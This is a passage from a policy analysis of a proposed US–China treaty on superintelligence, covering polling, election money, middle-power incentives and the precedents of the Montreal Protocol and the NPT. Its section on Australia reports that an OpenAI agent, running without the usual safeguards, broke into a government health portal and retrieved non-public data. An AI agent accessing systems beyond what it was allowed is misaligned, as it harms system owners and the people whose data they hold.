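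| COVID-19 | Severe, but governments blamed each other | Low | World Health Organization, without enforcement powers | Pandemic Agreement with weak commitments |
| AI incidents, 2026 | Small and scattered | Partial | Safety institutes, without emergency powers | Declarations and a planned incident channel |

By the paper's own criteria, nobody should have expected binding limits from incidents this small. Four months is also a short time. Regulators published the Basel III rules more than two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. States moved faster after Chernobyl, which Wilkinson and colleagues also mention. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had negotiated two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. Neither limited what reactors a country could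 build. So even after Chernobyl, states began with a duty to warn each other, though that duty was legally binding and open to all countries.

The incidents do give some support to the advice about preparation. Washington and Beijing could announce a channel in September partly because they had agreed to a dialogue in May, before the summer's alarm. The Call's signatories had no comparable institution to build on and could only ask UN members to explore creating one.

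A larger shock could make a treaty more likely or less likely. If an AI failure froze payments in New York and Shanghai on the same day, both governments would have strong reasons to accept limits. If it shut down hospitals in only one country, that country might blame the other and speed up its own AI development. Bessent already attributes AI-based attacks to Chinese models. An attack of disputed origin would probably divide the two governments, as COVID-19 did, rather than lead them to cooperate, as the financial crisis did, and detailed plans would do little to prevent that.

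### The case that a treaty would do harm

Trump's objection goes beyond feasibility. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", or anything that would control or stifle the technology. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, which relies on White House press pool reports, has "robust" instead of "globalist". The wording matters because opposition to globalist regulation leaves room for strict national laws or a deal with Xi, which opposition to robust regulation would rule out. Trump also said that week that he wanted "moderate regulations" together with Xi, which fits the first version better but suggests he would object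 to anything strict enough to slow American companies much.

One reason is financial, as he has said he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. The other is the race with China. According to Frudd, he told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". If that is true, an agreement that lets China catch up could harm the United States far more than lost profits would.

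An equal limit would set one country back more than the other. Under a ceiling well below today's models, such as the one MIRI proposes, the country with the better labs would lose more of its advantage. A ceiling at the level of today's best American models would preserve most of the American lead, so Beijing would have little reason to sign. This conflict would remain even if each side trusted the other to comply. It would matter less only if both governments came to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves rather than a prize.

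Bessent told CNBC that American labs must stay at the frontier because they offer the best protection against attacks that use Chinese models. He has a point about open-weight models, since a halt would leave attackers with the copies they had already downloaded while defenders waited for better tools. But the agents in the year's best-known breach ran on OpenAI's models. Bessent may have been thinking only of deliberate attacks, but then his argument does not address accidents at American labs, which a faster race would probably make more likely.

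A treaty might also protect the companies that are already ahead. A large lab can afford inspectors, lawyers and safety reports more easily than a start-up or a university can. A ceiling on training, such as MIRI's, would protect these companies more, because it could stop newcomers from building competitors to models that existing companies are still allowed to sell. MIRI's exemption for small training runs protects most academic research but not a company that wants to challenge OpenAI. Governments could respond with competition law or rules on access to existing models. Someone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone will tolerate market concentration, but a government with ordinary worries about AI has good reason to ask which companies a treaty would benefit.

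All these objections apply with most force to limits on training. They hardly touch an incident channel, which the Trump administration itself proposed.

### Enforcing existing law first

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch objects to a treaty for nearly the opposite reason. According to cash.ch, he thinks politicians are losing control of companies rather than of a technology. In his view, the EU and the US government could already hold the leading developers to account by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable for damage. He expects the reckless behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

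This has an advantage over a treaty because no government needs to wait for Beijing. The European Commission can also impose fines on that scale. Under the AI Act, it can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or up to $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

Prison sentences would be harder to impose. The AI Act does not provide for them, and American hacking law generally requires that someone intended to gain access without permission. A prosecutor would have difficulty proving intent when an agent broke into a system on its own during a test. Civil claims for negligence look more promising, but they come after the harm and depend on the victim finding out what happened. Regulators would also face the shortage of expertise that the Chatham House paper describes.

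Enforcement could make labs run their tests more securely and could increase the penalties for carelessness. It would not stop a careful company from legally building superintelligence, and American or European courts could do little about a lab in China that did not operate in their markets. Spielkamp's proposal therefore replaces some of the measures in the Call for Control, but not those MIRI wants. It is also compatible with a treaty. A government that has learned to investigate its own labs would be better able to carry one out, and other governments would have more reason to believe that it could.

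### What the public says it wants

If governments are reluctant, voters might push them. The clearest American figures on support for a halt come from a campaign group that wants one, so they should be treated with some care. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters, conducted on 19–20 February and weighted to match the 2024 electorate, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. In the survey, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

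The gap is far too wide for sampling error to explain, but the question's wording contributed to it. The question set a reasonable-sounding condition and mentioned no drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead. The survey's most quoted result, 80% to 10% for human control over fast development, came from a choice between two bundles of statements, one combining human oversight with privacy and the protection of children, the other combining fast progress with avoiding heavy rules. Someone who cared only about children's use of chatbots might have picked the first, so the result is poor evidence of support for any particular law. None of the published questions concerned a treaty or China. Americans might prefer a limit that also bound China, but those who distrust Beijing might doubt that it would comply.

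Surveys in other countries are less recent and rarely ask about a treaty either. ControlAI, another group that campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned a YouGov poll of more than 2,000 British adults in January 2025, in which 60% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. The Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, asked people in 25 countries in early 2025 how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew also found that a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, which is a discouraging sign for a treaty written by the United States and China.

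### Votes and laws

American opinion seems to have become more hostile to AI during 2026, and candidates noticed. In an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections on 3 November, cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* mentions exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote, but does not name the pollster.

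Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy. Public First, which wants stricter rules and received money from Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Her count combines the two industries, so it doesn't show the effect of AI money alone.

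It is also hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that helped the Democrats win control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres shaped several important races. In Ohio and Texas, Sherrod Brown and Gina Hinojosa campaigned on it and beat Republican incumbents. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in places that had seemed out of reach. And voters who oppose a nearby data centre may have no view on superintelligence.

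The elections have changed politicians' calculations more clearly than they have changed federal law. NDTV Profit notes that even some candidates backed by Leading the Future supported regulation. Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. The new House will include Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws. But two bills Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement in military uses of AI had not passed by late November, although they have much the same aim as the understanding Bessent described.

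The new Congress does not sit until January, and most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican help. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, and even that majority could not make a president ratify a treaty. Public anger could produce hearings, subpoenas and more state laws well before an international agreement. It could also weaken the argument that Washington will never restrain its own industry, which is the main American obstacle that both Leicht and Chatham House describe.

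## What middle powers would gain and lose by joining

Suppose Washington and Beijing overcame these obstacles and offered other states a treaty. Each middle power would then face a decision that can be written as a sum. It gains from joining if:

*risk removed by its own accession + benefits reserved for members + penalties avoided > cost of joining*

The losses from joining include the AI development a country gives up, the burden of inspections, missed chip sales and less freedom to buy from the cheapest supplier. Only differences between joining and staying out count as gains or losses. If other countries' restraint makes the world safer, a state benefits whether or not it joins, so this safety is not a gain from joining, and neither is access to chips the state can already buy.

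### The free-rider problem in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost a country ten years' GDP, and that its joining the treaty would cut the chance of one by 0.01 percentage points. The lower risk is worth 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001 of a year's GDP, or 0.1%. If joining costs 0.5% of a year's GDP, member benefits or avoided penalties must supply the other 0.4% for the country to break even, which is $8 billion for an economy of $2 trillion. All these amounts are present values, meaning that future gains and losses are converted to what they are worth today.

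Suppose 20 identical countries face this choice. The table shows one country's net gain, as a share of annual GDP, before any benefits or penalties.

| Other countries that join | If this country joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 19 | 1.5% | 1.9% |

The country is 0.4% better off outside the agreement, whatever the others do. But if all 20 countries reason this way, none joins and each misses out on a gain of 1.5%. This free-rider problem is harder to solve than an assurance problem, because each government would rather stay out even if it were certain that all the others would join.

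The result depends heavily on how much one country's accession matters. If it cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.01, joining would be worth its cost. This may be true of the Netherlands, because chip controls could hardly work without it, but it probably isn't true of Portugal. The result also depends on a government's beliefs about superintelligence. A government that considers it harmless or very distant would put the first term near zero and want other benefits to cover the whole 0.5%.

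A benefit for joining and an equal penalty for staying out give a country the same incentive to join, but the benefit leaves it better off. If the founders close the gap only by threatening penalties, the country joins and ends up 0.4% of GDP worse off than if they had left it alone. It will probably comply while looking for a way to leave.

A benefit is also worth less if the founders can withdraw it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a permanent benefit of 0.04% of GDP a year has a present value of 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8% of GDP, twice what the example requires. If there is also a 5% chance each year that the founders withdraw it, the value falls to about 0.04 / (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.4%, which is just enough. With a 15% chance, it falls to 0.2%. Governments have some reason to assume a high chance of withdrawal, since Chatham House lists climate accords, human rights systems and the World Health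 Organization among the commitments the United States has abandoned.

### What Pax Silica and the Quad already offer

The United States already promises benefits to its partners through Pax Silica, its supply-chain coalition. The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits members only to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, so none of them is obliged to provide it. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far. Those results include a training programme with Stanford University and a pilot project to modernise ports and customs, starting in Panama. A fund that would draw on Japanese, Singaporean and Emirati investors has yet to announce the early successes he thinks it needs.

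On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The signatories agree on what they should protect and resolve to set up working groups, but they do not promise any chips, models or money.

Through Pax Silica, the United States is also courting governments that regulate AI lightly, whereas a treaty would ask them to accept limits. In June, 35 economies signed a related statement that commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). If Japan already gets American chips as a partner, it gains nothing when the treaty's founders offer them again. Chip access would then influence Japan only if the founders threatened to cut off its existing supply.

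At their summit in Manila on 17 November, the leaders of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) approved $85 million to build up AI in the Indo-Pacific, Mohan reports in *Quad leaders back $85 mn AI push, Mumbai business forum*. The programme, called the AI Accelerator, is meant to coordinate and fund access to trusted AI, its deployment and technical assistance, according to ETV Bharat's *Quad Leaders Reaffirm Commitment To Free, Open Indo-Pacific* (2026). The Quad does not seem to be asking for limits on AI in return, so the programme is not a failed attempt to buy them. But several countries would share the $85 million, which is about 1% of what a single $2 trillion economy needs in the example.

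### Access to models

Chatham House found that many of these governments want access above all. At their June summit in Evian, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Foreign customers lost access to two of Anthropic's models that month. A contract would have given them little protection, because the company was obeying the US government.

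A member would be safer if it held a copy of the model on its own computers, since it could keep running that copy after a dispute. But labs guard their trained parameters closely, and each extra copy is another one that thieves could steal. The founders would probably allow members to hold copies only of older models, or only if they had very good security.

Once a government has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, neither Beijing nor anyone else can revoke its access. These models are cheap and, as Brookings noted, not far behind the best, so access to American models is worth only what they add beyond the Chinese ones.

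If a US–China treaty stopped companies in both countries from publishing powerful models, for safety reasons, free models would slowly fall behind the two countries' own, and access to those would become more valuable. A country that relies on free models would have plenty of reason to resent this, but no reason to stay out of the treaty because of it, since it would lose whether or not it joined.

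### Computing power

A data centre on a member's own territory could depend on US policy if an American company builds it, though it looks like a firmer benefit than an account with an American lab. On 20 November, Trump objected to American companies building data centres abroad, threatened those that went ahead with a "tremendous tax", and singled out a proposed site in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

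The threat may come to nothing. Trump had not yet told his staff about the idea, and nobody knew how he would enforce it, according to the AP report in WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. Only Congress can impose taxes, as The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) points out. But Washington had sponsored the June statement, whose signatories agreed to expand access to computing power and data centres, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The EU, to which Finland belongs, joined Pax Silica the same day. A European government that reads both statements will see a fairly high chance of revocation.

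Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, wants Europe to treat computing power much as her country treats its reserves of grain, fuel and medicine. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, she warned that a country might discover at the wrong moment that its promised access was conditional, though she thought competition between suppliers made this less likely. She also said computing power can't be stored like grain, because machines age and software changes. A country that owned its chips could therefore keep using them through a dispute of a year or two, but would eventually need replacements.

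The founders could reduce this risk by delivering chips in instalments, each one before the country took on the next obligation. If deliveries stopped, the country would take on no further obligations. That would protect it during the first few years, when it would probably trust the founders least.

### A share of the revenue

Money would help countries that have few data centres and little use for the most advanced models. If middle powers with a combined GDP of $20 trillion all needed the 0.4% in the example, the total would be $80 billion in present value, or $4 billion a year indefinitely at a 5% discount rate. Economists at the bank UBS think the largest technology companies could spend up to $1.8 trillion on AI next year, according to WFTV, and a year's payments would equal about 0.2% of that. The founders could afford this, though a government that expected AI to transform its economy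 would ask for much more.

It would be harder to guarantee that the revenue-sharing payments continued, because if Congress had to approve them every year, any hostile majority could end them. Members could instead tax AI sales in their own markets and keep the proceeds, while the United States promised not to retaliate with tariffs. The United States could still break that promise, but members would already have the money. Revenue sharing would work better with a treaty that set safety standards than with one that imposed a halt, because a halt would leave less revenue to share.

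### Expertise, warnings and the Australian case

Safety expertise is easy to provide and almost impossible to take back, because people who have learned to test a model keep that knowledge. But they also need access to the models and prompt notice when something goes wrong. Australia set up an AI Safety Institute in early 2026, months before an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal, and the institute still learned of the breach three months late.

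Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a dated account of the delay, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards got into the portal while researching medical spending and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. On 10 September, the company emailed a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Officials noticed the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

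OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and officials rated the incident as low impact. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first but now thinks it is better to warn people even with partial information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

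Australia is a treaty ally of the United States and belongs to both the Quad and Pax Silica, but these ties did not get it an early warning, because they are arrangements between governments and the information was inside a company. A useful promise of early warning would therefore need a US law requiring labs to notify a named office in the affected country within, for example, three days of finding an incident. Repealing the law would take an act of Congress, so the White House could not withdraw the promise on its own.

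Even a strict law would have cut only about a month from the 84 days, because OpenAI took roughly the first eight weeks to notice what had happened. The law would not have shortened the nine days that followed inside the Australian government.

Warnings are also a weak reason to join, because Australia can get many of them without a treaty. Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting regime, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. Membership would add warnings from labs that do no business in Australia, including most Chinese ones, and warnings of dangers that had not yet reached the country. But the founders would gain little by not telling a non-member about an AI agent spreading between networks, so a threat to withhold such warnings would not be very credible.

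### Security guarantees

A promise of protection would matter most to a state that feared a stronger neighbour or the founders themselves. Such promises have a poor record when given in exchange for disarmament. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, and the United States and Britain did not go to war over it.

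American guarantees to Japan and South Korea are more credible because American troops live there and would come under fire in an attack. But both countries already have that protection, so it would count as a gain from the treaty only if the United States threatened to remove it. A joint guarantee from the United States and China would have an obvious gap in Asia, where several governments mainly fear China. The most the two powers could plausibly add is a promise not to use AI to attack or coerce members, and other countries would struggle to check whether they were keeping it.

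### What the ozone treaty did

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used both penalties and payments to bring states in. It took effect once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Each new member left outsiders with fewer trading partners, so refusing to join became more damaging over time.

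The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to comply. China and India still did not join at first because they wanted richer countries to pay for the switch to other chemicals. In 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost. It had $160 million for its first three years, with a further $80 million available if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and every UN member state has joined the protocol.

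The fund's designers also made its money fairly hard to withdraw. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on the committee that runs it, and a contested decision needs a majority in both groups. If a developing country can't meet its obligations because the money has not arrived, it can notify the other parties, who may not start non-compliance proceedings until they have considered its case. A founder that stops paying therefore risks losing the restraint it was paying for. An AI treaty would need a similar link between payment and restraint.

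The parallel with AI fails in several ways. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, so refrigerator makers gave up very little, whereas a country that forgoes more powerful AI has no obvious substitute. The United States also stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that acting alone would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A country that stopped developing more powerful AI on its own might just let its rival take the lead.

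Trade rules would also catch less. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Much of what AI produces would pose the same problem, since a car designed with a forbidden model looks like any other car. Governments could more easily block imports of chips and cloud services.

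One country that stayed out of an AI treaty could also do far more damage than a small country that kept making CFCs, whose production would have thinned the ozone layer only a little. Finally, the Multilateral Fund pays poorer states, but some of the countries an AI treaty most needs are rich. Voters would probably support a fund for Kenya more readily than compensation for Dutch and Korean chip companies.

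### Offers that would test different states

Governments often give several reasons for staying out of an agreement. A well-designed offer would fully address one of them to see whether the others still mattered. The groups below overlap. Japan, for example, is both a chip supplier and a close American ally.

Joining would be expensive for a state that supplies chip technology, such as the Netherlands. ASML's sales in 2024 were about €28 billion, equal to 2.5% of Dutch GDP. If a treaty cut them by a fifth, the company would lose sales worth 0.5% of GDP every year, though part of the loss would fall on its foreign suppliers. The Netherlands also has reason to bargain while its leverage lasts. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) notes that South Korea built up its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to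 it in 2019. The founders could guarantee ten years of purchases and, before the limits took effect, pay the money into an account they didn't control. If the Dutch government still refused, it would probably want a vote on which chip research the treaty restricted.

The United Arab Emirates, an energy-rich investor, wants its data centres to be full and its stakes in AI companies to keep their value. It has already shown some willingness to accept supervision in return. In February, the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced a framework to meet Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News. A suitable offer would let Emirati owners keep a fixed quota of advanced chips and use them for permitted work, provided that American and Chinese inspectors could enter the sites at any time. Washington would also have to drop the idea of taxing American companies that build in the UAE.

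By joining, a large developing state such as India would mostly give up future growth, and Chinese open-weight models provide a cheap alternative to whatever the founders promise. India has signed the San Francisco declaration and helped launch the Quad's programme, so it will accept American help when this doesn't restrict its choices. The founders could offer a fund like the Montreal Protocol's, with half the votes for developing countries, and let recipients keep using Chinese models and belong to other groups. If India accepted, that would show money and access were its main concerns, whereas a refusal would probably mean it objected to the two powers writing the rules at all, in which case a larger fund would not help much.

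A close ally such as Australia already has access to American chips and military protection, so most of the possible benefits would add little. It might sign simply because the United States asked, and then do the minimum. Australia would be most likely to give active support if it received every incident warning at the same time as China and its safety institute took part in the tests. These concessions would require almost nothing of the founders, so if they refused, Australia would have good reason to doubt their more demanding promises.

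## When other states would regard a two-power treaty as illegitimate

A government that objects to two foreign powers writing the rules is questioning the treaty's legitimacy. Legitimacy can come from procedure or from results, a distinction the political scientist Fritz Scharpf introduced in his work on the European Union. He argued that the EU could justify its authority either by letting people participate or by solving their problems. Scholars have since used the distinction to study why people accept international organisations.

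Whether a treaty deserves acceptance is a separate question from whether it will be accepted. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that one could argue global AI rules are democratically legitimate only if people can influence how governments make them. A treaty that fails this test might still be popular, and its survival depends mainly on what governments and voters believe about it.

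### What voters care about

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) compared how procedure and results affect people's confidence in such bodies. In a survey experiment, the researchers asked about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States to rate their confidence in the UN or the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 0 to 10. Most respondents first read a favourable sentence about the organisation, for instance that it holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group read nothing. The researchers assigned the sentences at random, so they could attribute differences in confidence to what people had read.

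| Subject of the sentence | Source of legitimacy | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Results | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Transparent decision-making | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Results | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | Results | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.26 |

The three sentences about procedure raised confidence by an average of 0.38 points and the three about results by 0.43, a difference too small to show which matters more. The sentence about an equal say had the smallest effect and the one about efficiency had a larger one, which is mildly encouraging for supporters of a small, fast council.

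However, respondents read only good news about existing organisations. None read that two states held all the votes, and people usually react more strongly to bad news. Five of the six sentences made a statistically significant difference for the IMF, but only two (on transparency and democracy) did for the UN's work on military conflict, and none did for its work on climate change. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may demand more of organisations with more power over their members. If so, they would demand a lot of a council that could close data centres.

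In a more recent experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first raised the likelihood that people would choose a proposal by 12 percentage points, while making the rules international raised it by only about three.

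People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference, so support for international rules was weakest in the two countries that would write the treaty. Respondents with high incomes, university education and professional jobs did not differ significantly from the rest on this point. But the proposals did not specify which governments would write the international rules, so people who preferred such rules may still dislike a treaty written by the US and China.

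Many people apparently accept strong international rules and special rights for large states, but would like their own country to be among them. Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations* describes a 2019 experiment in which 7,610 people in six countries chose between designs for the UN. On average, they did not want to abolish vetoes. People in Argentina, India and Spain disliked the present list of veto holders, while people in China, Russia and the United States liked it, but both groups favoured giving vetoes to other major countries as well. The least popular option in all six countries was to make decisions binding only on states that volunteered.

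### What governments object to

Governments put more weight on procedure, at least in public. In *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, Binder and Heupel (2015) classified what states said about the Council in General Assembly debates between 1991 and 2009. Criticism far outweighed praise, and states complained about procedure more than about results. Democracies, OECD members (mostly rich countries) and states with a seat on the Council were less critical.

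The Security Council has ten elected members alongside its five permanent ones, so it is more inclusive than the two-member council in MIRI's draft would be at first. It has lasted despite decades of complaints. Binder and Heupel note that states may comply with an institution because they fear punishment or benefit from complying, even if they don't think it is legitimate. A two-power treaty could probably last for some time for the same reasons, but its founders would have to keep up the threats and benefits.

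### The nuclear precedent

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty (NPT) is the main example of an unequal treaty that nearly every country joined. It let the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All other members promised not to acquire any and had to let international inspectors check their nuclear material.

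In return, the non-nuclear states received two promises. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to help one another use it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. The identical drafts that Washington and Moscow presented in August 1967 had no disarmament article, and Mexico and other members of the negotiating committee pressed for one. Italy and others wanted a limit on the treaty's duration, and the final text required a decision on extending it after 25 years. States began to sign in July 1968, so these improvements took a little over ten months.

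India sat on the same committee but refused to sign. It wanted the nuclear powers to accept obligations that balanced those of other states, and it was more immediately worried about China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister later that year, called the system "nuclear apartheid". In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to supply India's civilian programme anyway. India got much of what Article IV offers without giving up its bombs, which sets an awkward precedent for an AI treaty that reserves benefits for its members.

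Other states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty slowly. France and China stayed out until 1992, and Brazil, which had also called the treaty discriminatory, did not join until 1998. In 1995 the members agreed without a vote to extend the treaty indefinitely. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Nearly every state joined, but not necessarily because it thought the bargain fair. Most members had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up little, and their neighbours made the same promise. West Germany and Japan had American protection. Resentment has also lasted. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin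 end historic summit*, 2026). In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The NPT shows that states will accept an unequal treaty if it makes them safer, requires them to give up little they were planning to do, and includes a promise that the inequality will shrink. It also shows that this promise is hard to enforce once everyone has joined.

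Other states would be less likely to accept an AI treaty on the NPT's terms. A country can have nuclear power without nuclear weapons, but the same AI model might help with both medicines and cyberattacks, so limits on it would affect much of the civilian economy. An exemption for the leading states would also be worth more, because they could use their AI to become richer and build better AI, while a nuclear arsenal mostly costs money. And the NPT survived India's bomb and a 28-year wait for Brazil to join, but an AI halt might not survive a single holdout.

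The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons, whereas MIRI's draft applies its training limits to every state but has the United States and China run the system. India could object to their control over decisions, but it could hardly claim that they had kept forbidden technology for themselves.

### The Baruch Plan

A treaty that treats all states equally can also fail. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity in every country, starting with uranium mining. No state could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would destroy its bombs, but only once the controls were working.

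In negotiations over the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union wanted American bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto, since most UN members at the time sided with Washington. The plan failed in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin might have refused any plan that denied him a bomb, but the terms gave him good reasons to refuse, because his country would have had to admit inspectors while its rival was still armed. An AI treaty that froze development in other countries immediately, and in the United States and China a few years later, would have the same problem.

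### Fixing the features most likely to provoke rejection

Five features would be most likely to make other states reject a treaty: rules written without them, exemptions for the two leaders, permanent vetoes, control of civilian technology and the use of force against non-members. The founders could soften each feature, though doing so would have drawbacks.

The United States and China could let a committee of about twenty states amend their joint draft within a fixed period. If this took ten months, as it did for the NPT, AI developers would have ten more months to improve their methods. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a given amount of training computation would be about 2.5 times as effective by the end. The two countries could limit the damage by freezing the largest training runs while the committee worked.

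A treaty could easily remove exemptions on paper by applying the same limits to American and Chinese labs and armed forces as to everyone else. Other states would want proof of compliance, but letting inspectors from many countries into military data centres would create more chances for theft. The two powers might accept a smaller team from a few countries they both trusted. If they insisted on exemptions, an expiry date in the treaty would be worth more to other states than another promise to negotiate in good faith.

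Giving more states a veto is the popular remedy, but it is also the one most likely to cause deadlock. If each veto holder independently blocked one decision in ten, a council with two veto holders would pass 81% of its decisions, one with five would pass 59%, and one with ten would pass only 35%.

| Voting rule | Who can block a decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A veto for each founder | The United States or China alone | Either can protect its own labs |
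| A veto only when both founders object | The United States and China together | A founder that expects to be outvoted may not sign |
| Separate majorities among states with large AI industries and among the rest | Half of either group | Slower decisions, and arguments over who belongs in which group |
| An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object | Three-quarters of the council | Hostile states can request inspections to spy or cause trouble |

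Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a short-notice inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's council votes to stop it within 12 hours. This rule suits inspections better than changes to the training limits, which are less urgent. A sensible treaty would probably use different rules for different decisions, for example by letting the founders block a looser limit but not an inspection of their own sites.

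The founders could limit control over civilian technology by listing permitted uses, such as medical imaging and weather forecasting, and treating a request as approved if inspectors did not answer within 30 days. This would protect a Brazilian university whose request inspectors ignored, but it would also make it easier for cheats to pass off prohibited work as a permitted use. Iran defended its uranium enrichment as peaceful under Article IV of the NPT, while producing material far closer to weapons grade than its power reactor needed.

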